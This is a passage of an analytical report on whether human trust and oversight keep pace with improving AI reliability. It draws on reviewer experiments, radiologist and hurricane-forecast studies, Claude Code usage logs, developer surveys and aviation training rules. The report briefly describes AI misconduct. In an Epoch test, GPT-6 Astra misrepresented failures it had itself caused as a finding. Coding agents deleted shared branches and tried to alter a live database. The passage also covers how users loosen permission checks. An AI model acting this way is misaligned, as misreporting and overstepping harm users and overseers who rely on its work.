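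Participants who rated themselves as more proficient in Python programming did better, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowledge of the work may therefore help an overseer more than familiarity with the tool. But four of every six tasks contained defects, so participants had far more practice at finding them than a reviewer gets from a 99% reliable model.

### How much of an improvement can be lost

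These experiments make it plausible that reviewers would catch a much smaller share of errors after a big improvement, but none measured the same reviewers before and after a model's error rate fell from 10% to 1%. To illustrate such a drop with the insurance example, suppose the reviewer catches 60% of errors under the old model and 14% under the new one. The 14% is close to the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and the 60% is higher than the experts in *EduPanel* managed.

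| Per 1,000 summaries | Before the update | After, detection still 60% | After, detection falls to 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Caught | 60 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Missed | 40 | 4 | 8.6 |
| Reviews per caught error | 17 | 167 | 714 |

Customers are still much better off after the update, with 8.6 missed errors instead of 40. The reviewer misses more than twice as many errors as one who still catches 60%, but there are now only ten errors in total, so even a reviewer who caught none would miss fewer than before.

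A small improvement in reliability is more easily cancelled out when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. If reviewers were catching 60% of errors and an update reduces the number of errors from 100 to 70, more errors get through than before once the detection rate drops below 43%. A modest update that makes reviewers relax could therefore let more errors through than a large one.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. The update cuts missed errors from 40 to 8.6, which lowers total harm unless the average missed error is now about 4.7 times as harmful as before. That could happen if the new model had stopped making trivial mistakes, such as misspelled names, but still sometimes approved payments to the wrong person. It also depends on which errors the reviewer catches. In *EduPanel*, experts were better at catching larger errors, which would reduce the remaining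 harm if larger errors are also more harmful.

The falling detection rate has a greater effect on whether the review is worth the time it takes. At two minutes a summary, the reviewer used to spend about 33 minutes for each error caught. After the update, they spend about five and a half hours if they still catch 60% of errors, but nearly 24 hours if they catch 14%. If a missed error takes eight hours to fix, reading every summary saves time at the higher detection rate but takes more time than it saves at the lower one.

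## Experts who give an improved system too little weight

A reviewer can lose the benefit of an update by missing the new model's rare errors or by overruling its correct outputs. Experts are the most likely to overrule a system, because they have their own view of each case and are often responsible for the result. Researchers have found some experts who gave an AI too little weight and others who gave it too much. Few of these researchers observed the same people before and after a system improved, so an expert's low trust in an AI does not necessarily mean that trust has lagged behind the system's improvement.

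### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people who had to choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People were especially unwilling to use the algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human when both made the same mistake.

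Reacting more harshly to a machine's mistake than to a person's can be reasonable, because a program that misreads one kind of invoice will probably misread the next one too, whereas a person may notice the mistake and stop making it. That reason no longer applies once the supplier replaces the program. The old version's errors should then count for less than a colleague's errors from the same period, because the colleague is at least still the same person. The people in Dietvorst's experiments had a weaker excuse for reacting harshly, since they had also seen that the algorithm was better overall.

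Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people generally prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from another person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible because they concern people in different positions. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion in people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while most of Logg's participants had seen no such mistakes. A working reviewer has usually seen the system fail, knows the subject and is comparing the output with their own judgement. All three factors make aversion more likely, even if the general public welcomes advice from algorithms.

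Averages also hide large differences between people. *In Praise of Computation* reports that about half of people chose a human decision-maker and half chose an algorithm. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others didn't. A manager who circulates a new model's test results should probably expect many reviewers to shift towards the model and many others not to.

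Experts may resist a system partly because they want control over its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This seems to conflict with Honeycutt and colleagues' face-detection experiment, in which people who corrected a system's output trusted it less. But Honeycutt's team measured trust and Dietvorst's measured use, and a reviewer who can edit every output may use the system more while trusting it less.

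### How much weight radiologists gave an AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measures how much weight experts give an AI's predictions. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of disease, sometimes with the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and an earlier version of the paper from June 2023, so the results don't describe current systems.

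Even this old AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against a panel of five chest specialists. Seeing its predictions shifted the radiologists' estimates toward the AI's, shrinking the gap by 18%, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average.

To find out what went wrong, the team looked at 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI. The model that best fitted their answers can be written in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

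new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. If someone gave full weight to two independent sources, both exponents would be 1. The radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI's prediction is ten times likelier if the disease is present.

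| | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Radiologist's own estimate | 20% |
| Estimate after seeing the AI's prediction, with the fitted weights | 35% |
| Correct estimate if all of the AI's evidence is new | 71% |
| Correct estimate if the radiologist has already counted all of it | 20% |

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists generally gave the AI's evidence too little weight, but also treated it as if it were independent of their own. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so if both are reacting to the same shadow, the AI's prediction adds little. Radiologists who treat that prediction as independent count the same evidence twice.

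Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why it failed to help, because someone who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right answer. Double counting can push people in the wrong direction. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct use of both sources would have lowered them. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore have made some of their readings worse.

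Few of the experts said they distrusted the AI. In a survey at the end, 16% considered it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice.

The AI stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the results can't show why the radiologists gave it too little weight. About 60% of them had used AI tools for radiology before, and some may have judged CheXpert based on an earlier, worse tool. Others may have been overconfident in their own readings, in which case they would have given a colleague's opinion just as little weight.

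### Doctors working with language models

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

The doctors with GPT-4 evidently got little of the benefit available to them. That doesn't prove they dismissed good advice, because they asked their own questions and may have received worse answers than the model gave when working alone with a prompt the researchers wrote.

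A 2025 trial by Goh's group partly reversed the result. This time 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care, which involves more judgement than naming a disease. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it and roughly the same as GPT-4 alone. The two trials used different tasks, so the improvement doesn't show that doctors had learned to use the model better.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The pair tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

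If that pattern holds over time, human review can go from useful to harmful when an update makes a model better at the task than its reviewer, as could happen with the insurance reviewer.

This comparison is demanding, however, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI is better at a task, so it can't always choose the better one. A team can also fall short because the person follows the AI's mistakes, as Shi's raters did. The experiments were published before mid-2023, so they mostly tested AI systems much weaker than today's.

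### Hurricane forecasters and a much better model

Hurricane forecasting comes closer to a real test of whether experts' trust lags behind a system's reliability, because the technology improved quickly and forecasters learn within days whether they were right. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many computer models, including one from Google DeepMind, before issuing the official forecast of each storm's path. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an advance that used to take about a decade.

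According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), DeepMind's model had the most accurate storm tracks of the 2025 Atlantic season, and the National Hurricane Center's official forecast came second. The center's own review of the eastern Pacific, quoted in The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*, also found that the model beat the official forecast at lead times of two to five days.

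A year later, the official forecast was still less accurate than the model's. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, gives figures up to 6 September 2026 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. The model's track errors were smaller than the official forecast's, by as much as 30% at five days. With a 30% smaller error, the model would miss by 140 nautical miles if the official forecast missed by 200.

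Forecasters could have closed that gap by copying the model's track, but they also want their forecasts to stay steady. A computer model can shift a storm's path one way and then back six hours later, and officials can't order and cancel an evacuation each time. The center therefore moves its forecast gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows the benefit of this. DeepMind's model had much lower track errors overall than the official forecast, but its early forecasts jumped around while the center's moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and with more consistent timing.

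A rough calculation suggests that caution of this kind explains only part of the gap. Suppose forecasters move their track halfway towards the model's every six hours. If the model's track shifted and stayed in its new position, they would cover 94% of the distance within a day, and their forecast would be about six hours behind on average. Google DeepMind estimates its model's advantage over earlier models at about a day. Forecasters would have to adjust much more slowly than this to lose most of that advantage through caution alone.

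Franklin's data would allow a better test. An analyst could smooth the model's successive tracks until they were as steady as the official ones, then compare the errors. If the smoothed tracks still had smaller errors, that would mean the forecasters had given too much weight to weaker guidance.

Forecasters had reasons not to switch entirely after one good season. A season has a limited number of storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong together, so a hundred forecasts provide much less evidence than a hundred separate cases would. Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on another. In 2025, the European forecasting centre's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting tracks, but its predictions of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from past climate. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026, partway through the next season.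 In 2026, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast on strength.

The forecasters did use the model in some cases. Google DeepMind credits it with helping the center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica in 2025. Most likely, forecasters took the model seriously from the start but still gave its tracks somewhat too little weight a year later.

### The same grade from a person or an AI

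None of this evidence shows that experts discount advice because a machine produced it. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) note in *AI adoption by human experts* that little is known about how experts weigh AI signals against the tools they already use. One way to test whether experts discount machine advice is to give them identical advice and change only its stated source.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on teachers' reluctance to correct harsh AI grades. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct and a fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and a fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

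| | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Grade too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Goulas and colleagues estimate a 22% difference for the harsh grade after statistical adjustment, though the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The difference for the lenient grade could have been due to chance. So the label either made teachers defer more, the reverse of algorithm aversion, or made no clear difference.

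On average, these teachers rated the AI's grading ability below the colleague's, whether the grade was harsh or lenient, and they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. That makes the paper's main explanation hard to accept as it stands. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the deference to the AI seeming more competent when the grade was harsh, but the average ratings show only that it trailed the colleague by less in that case. The study also collected the ratings after the teachers had chosen a grade, so some teachers may have been justifying their choice.

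Conversely, few of the radiologists called the AI inaccurate, but they gave it little weight. Experts' general opinion of AI is evidently a poor guide to how they will treat a particular output.

In the study by Goulas and colleagues, teachers judged a colleague differently depending on whether they saw a lenient or a harsh grade from that colleague, but their view of the AI hardly depended on which grade it had given. Goulas and colleagues infer that people see algorithms as fixed sets of rules. A reviewer who thinks this way might not expect a system to improve, and might look less for signs of improvement. But each teacher saw a single grade and no record of accuracy, so the idea needs testing on a system that changes. By contrast, participants in the study by Pareek and colleagues readily believed that an AI had improved once a message told them about an update.

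The task was also easier than most real reviewing, because the list made the fair grade rather obvious and no student's future depended on it. Teachers who were tired or reviewing ambiguous essays might rely more on an AI, or more on their own reading.

### When experts are right to hold back

An expert who overrules a more accurate system may have information that the system lacks. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be pus from pneumonia, but cancer is more likely if there is no cough in the patient's notes. In Agarwal's experiment, CheXpert was not given those notes. Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's verdict, while the AI's predictions did not improve them on average.

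Agarwal and colleagues scored accuracy by how often a reader gives a diseased case a higher probability of disease than a healthy one. The AI did this 85% of the time, and an ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have done so 88% of the time. The radiologists' knowledge could therefore improve accuracy, but not nearly enough to justify giving the AI only a quarter of its proper weight.

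This justification for overruling a system may no longer hold after the system changes. If the insurer's next model could read customers' letters as well as their claim forms, a reviewer who used to correct summaries by checking the letters would no longer have that advantage, but might keep correcting summaries out of habit.

Accountability is a weaker justification for discounting an AI's advice than it may appear. A doctor who fears being sued for a missed disease might accept an AI's result when it detects a disease but not when it rules one out. Agarwal and colleagues tested for this and found that radiologists lowered their estimates of the chance of disease when the AI was confident that there was none. However, nobody could sue over the old cases used in the study, so the same radiologists may be more cautious at work.

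Some objections to AI have nothing to do with accuracy. When the Greek teachers explained their reservations, about three in four raised moral concerns, such as whether an AI would take account of a student's illness or difficult home life. A more accurate grader wouldn't resolve these concerns, so a teacher who still has them after an update isn't giving the improvement too little weight.

Experts may also be right that a new model isn't good enough. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

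The remaining faults could mislead a careless reader. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited other models' answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the report.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and again none met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An expert who had used both models and ignored the index would have judged them more accurately than one who relied on it.

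But the same results show that a justified opinion can quickly go out of date. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in about three weeks, so someone who had read the October results carefully would have underestimated the best model by mid-November. They would still have been right to check all its work, since no task met the standard in either round.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An employee who kept redrawing those charts by hand would be giving the model too little weight, though it would still be reasonable to check its research plans.

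## Records of use and repeated surveys

Most experiments follow people for no more than a few hours, but a company can see how customers use its AI product for months. Its logs record how much people rely on the system, such as how often they let it work unchecked. Annual surveys record how much people say they trust AI. Neither source usually measures how often the system was wrong, so a change in reliance or reported trust may be unrelated to reliability.

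### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with its Claude models, many of them in the programming agent Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could turn on full auto-approval instead.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

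Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This probably explains only part of the rise in interruptions. If the interruption rate within each kind of session stayed the same while the share of auto-approved sessions rose from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others to produce the overall rise. More likely, experienced users also interrupt more within each kind of session, perhaps because they attempt harder tasks.

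Users sometimes interrupt an agent without having caught an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to carry on alone.

The most experienced users were also unusual. The comparison covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably used it less or given it up. If a fifth of new users always auto-approved, and they were 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions, they would make up 40% of the users who reached that point, even if nobody changed their behaviour. An analyst could rule this out by following the same people from their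 first session to their 750th.

### Longer runs, with no jump at each release

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The rise was smooth, although Anthropic released new models during that time. If people let the agent run for as long as the newest model could manage, the curve should jump at each release and stay flat in between. One would expect a steady rise if users came to trust the agent gradually through using it.

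However, a trust lag would also smooth out the effect of a release. If users needed weeks to discover what a new model could do, the curve would bend upwards after the release instead of jumping, and the next model might arrive before the curve levelled off. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which spreads any sudden change over a week. The smooth curve therefore fits both trust that grows with use, whatever the model, and trust that responds to each new model after a delay.

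A changing mix of users could produce the same curve. Suppose that heavy users account for 1% of all turns, that 10% of their turns last more than 25 minutes and 5% last more than 45, and that nobody else has turns this long. The 99.9th percentile is then 25 minutes. If heavy users' share of turns doubles to 2%, the percentile rises to 45 minutes, even though every user behaves as before. A change in the mix may also explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

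People were also giving the agent different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The average session's estimated value, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose by 27%. Bigger jobs will produce longer runs even if users trust the agent no more than before.

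The same analysis suggests how much the type of work can distort comparisons between users. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for people who seemed expert in the task and five for apparent novices, a difference of 140%. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up a five-point expertise scale was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. A similar adjustment might also shrink the difference in auto-approval between new and experienced users.

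Anthropic's daily improvements to Claude Code itself are another possible cause. Some of them, though, would have shortened turns, because a faster agent finishes the same job sooner.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude itself. Staff may have trusted Claude more, or it may have given them fewer reasons to step in. It isn't possible to tell from these figures whether staff became more willing to leave an error alone, because the hardest tasks were only part of the work and the fall in failures depends on the starting success rate. If success rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, slightly more than the 39% fall in interventions, but if it rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by only 25%.

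### Whether people grant too little freedom

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, trust in these agents lags behind their ability. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies benefit when people hand more work to AI, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

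Part of that evidence is a comparison with tests by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the model ran. METR also tested the model without human involvement or real consequences.

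The success rate is a more serious problem for the comparison. A model that fails half the time isn't ready to work unsupervised, unless its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of failure is the same for each minute of a task's length. A model that succeeds on half of five-hour tasks would then succeed on 90% of 46-minute tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. A user who needs 99% reliability could therefore be right to keep tasks short, despite the five-hour estimate.

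Short turns also don't show that users are holding the agent back, because someone who asks for a one-line correction gets a short turn however much freedom they allow the agent. To demonstrate an overhang, Anthropic would need to show that people often stopped or rechecked work that would have succeeded, or avoided giving the agent jobs it could have done well.

People already give AI more freedom on some complex work. Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions that customers' software had requested from Claude. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so letting the agent proceed may often have been reasonable. But that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and Claude had to infer the consequences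 from limited context.

Agents with more freedom can also do more damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, and that tried to alter a live database. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its models' intrusions into real systems during tests is another reason for caution.

### Approvals and standing permissions

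The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts in mid-2026 was up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. But people who approve everything are the most likely to turn the prompts off, which should leave a more careful group and lower the approval rate. The rate could have risen because those who still saw prompts had become less careful, because the agent was proposing better commands, or both.

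A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The evidence that reviewers may pay little attention when they approve comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command.

Users were much stricter with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude submitted for approval, Anthropic reports. Plans are easier to judge than technical commands, and users see fewer of them. Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they want something different. The contrast fits the later study of Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. These users seem to have concentrated on the plan, so they could miss a harmful command that follows from a sensible one.

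Many users had also stopped seeing some prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without asking. Separately, 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for a command or switched off permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Some of these rules allow more than they appear to. Only 5% of users had explicitly allowed every command, but another 43% had allowed any program written in a language such as Python. Since a short Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule almost equivalent in practice.

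The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. This could happen without trust rising. The share would grow at about that rate if 2% of the users without a rule wrote one each week and nobody deleted theirs. A user might write a rule on a busy afternoon and never reconsider it.

Standing rules can also remain in force after a model is replaced. A user who has seen hundreds of harmless commands from one model may allow all Python programs, and that permission then applies to the next model too. Vercel's data suggest that developers often change models within a few months, so one rule could easily cover several models. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions, suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves that mode.

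Claude Code's logs became harder to interpret as a record of trust after August 2026, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers. A person who keeps a default may have thought carefully about it or may not have noticed it.

The amount of work can also force people to check less. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In response, employees built tools to keep track of the agents.

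### Developers' answers from year to year

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the figures for AI use up to 2025, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* compares trust in 2024 and 2025. The latest figures come from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

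| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | – | 43% | 33% | Question changed |
| Have a favourable view of using AI | Over 70% | Over 70% | 60% | 62% |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 points while trust fell by 10 points. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46% of respondents actively distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and 3% highly trusted it.

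Trust can fall even when a tool improves, if people also use it more. Suppose a developer goes from 100 requests a week to 300 while the tool's reliability rises from 80% to 90%. The developer now sees 30 errors a week instead of 20. Someone who remembers the number of errors better than the rate would conclude that the tool had got worse. The most common complaint in 2025, from 66% of respondents, was about answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and such errors take time to find.

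Late adopters may also have been more sceptical to begin with, and the survey included people who didn't use AI. Nearly as many people answered the question about trust as the one about use, so most of the 16% who neither used AI nor planned to must have answered both. If none of them trusted it, 39% of everyone else would have trusted it.

On a related question, Stack Overflow's summary doesn't match its detailed results. In the detailed results for 2025, 41% rated AI as bad or very poor at complex tasks, and 29% rated it good or very good. The summary instead gives 29% as the share of professional developers who thought AI struggled with such tasks, so the fall it reports from 35% in 2024 may not reflect growing confidence.

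Stack Overflow reports a sudden recovery in 2026, with more than 87% of respondents having some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before (although its 2025 report gave that year's figure as 33%). Most of this jump may come from new answer options. In 2025, respondents chose a point between "highly trust" and "highly distrust", whereas in 2026 they chose the situations in which they trusted AI.

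| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% combines every answer except "don't trust it" and "not sure". A developer who distrusts AI and checks everything it writes could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the most popular answer in 2026 without changing their mind. The new question is still useful because it separates trust by stakes and ease of checking; only 6.6% trusted AI with important decisions.

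The question about favourable views changed less, and the total share of favourable answers rose by only two points. "Very favourable" answers rose from 23% to 32%, but the next option down had changed from "favourable" to "somewhat favourable", which may have led some people to choose the higher one. Unfavourable answers rose slightly, from 20% to 22%.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the survey's question about use changed too, from AI in the "development process" to AI tools or agents at work. The survey also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. But Stack Overflow repeated its 2025 question about agents in a separate poll in April 2026. According to a repost of the results on traeai, 40% of developers used agents daily, up from 15% of professional developers in 2025. The two groups of respondents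 may differ, but use seems to have grown much faster than favourable opinion.

The surveys have never used a random sample. Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own channels, and their number fell from 49,009 in 2025 (ADTmag, 2026) to 30,903 in 2026. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions. If the developers who rely most on AI have stopped visiting, the survey will miss many of the people whose trust has risen most.

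People who use AI more also report fewer doubts. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a poll in which 47% of weekly users said a lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. A single poll can't show whether use builds trust, as Anthropic's study suggests, or whether people use AI more because they trust it.

### Agreement about the present

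*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults had similar views of what AI could already do in August 2026. If the public's trust lagged far behind AI's progress, one would expect the people who build AI to rate its current abilities much more highly than the public does.

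Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

This is some evidence against a large lag in the public's general picture of AI, but a reviewer needs to know how often AI makes errors on a particular task. Two people who agree that AI can summarise an insurance claim may still disagree about whether it makes an error in one summary out of ten or one out of 100, or they may agree on a rate that is wrong.

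Expectations about AI progress still affect how far trust lags behind reliability. Someone who expects little change has less reason to retest a system that failed last month, and may keep relying on an old impression.

Staff also reported larger time savings from AI. On tasks that suit AI well, 59% of staff said they finished in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI at work. Staff may have better tools, more practice or work that suits AI better. They may also spend less time checking, which could explain part of the difference. If a task takes an hour by hand and AI drafts it in five minutes, a person who checks the draft for ten minutes finishes in a quarter of the time, while one who checks for 40 minutes takes three-quarters of it.

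### Years of work with a changing system

Logs and multiple-choice surveys can show little about why people override a system. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts came to trust it over time, although they could clearly describe its faults.

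Frequent efforts to improve the system disrupted that trust. These efforts and the system's inconsistent behavior made the system harder for the experts to understand and control. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape, weight and edge. The cook would have to relearn the knife after every change, even if it got sharper each time.

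This seems to conflict with the smooth curve in Anthropic's study, where new models had no visible effect on the longest runs. But that curve combined a huge number of users, so some could have become warier after a release while others gave the agent more freedom. The logistics experts also had to work with a single system and its plans, whereas a programmer can often test new code by running it. The interviews relied on memory and covered one working environment, so they can't show how common such disruption is or how long it lasts.

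To protect their colleagues' well-being, the experts also overrode some of the system's correct decisions. An analyst with only the override log would probably count these cases as underreliance. But a more accurate system wouldn't reduce these overrides unless it also accounted for the colleagues' well-being.

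## How aviation, medicine and manufacturing handle changes in a supervised system

US rules require airlines to train pilots on the differences in a new version of an aircraft before they fly it. Regulators in medicine and manufacturing have their own rules for when people must check a system more closely. Most of these rules assume that the system rarely changes or that someone can list the changes, and both assumptions may be false for an AI model.

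### Grading what pilots must relearn

In the US, pilots who are qualified on one version of an aircraft may need "differences training" before they can fly another. For airlines, this training must match the full initial course unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) removes subjects or manoeuvres that it finds unnecessary.

The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes how a board of FAA staff sets the minimum training. The manufacturer proposes a course, and the board selects pilots to take it and then tests them to find out whether it worked. The board can also have them fly realistic airline trips, to see what mistakes the differences between versions cause and whether switching between them creates problems.

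The board grades the training on five levels.

| Level | Typical training |
|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as revised pages of a manual |
| B | Slides, videos or computer lessons |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | Practice of manoeuvres on a more advanced device or simulator |
| E | Extensive training in a full simulator or the aircraft |

Versions of an aircraft certified under the same design approval share one pilot qualification if the training differences between them are no greater than Level D. An FAA notice reproduced by Justia (2007) gives the example of the Boeing 767-400, whose displays and switches put it at Level D compared with the 767-200.

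This procedure tests people on the new system before they're responsible for it, which few of the AI deployments described so far have done. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less training. But its value depends on how well the board knows what has changed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it with little extra training. The FAA required Level B training, which pilots could complete with computer lessons and no time in a simulator.

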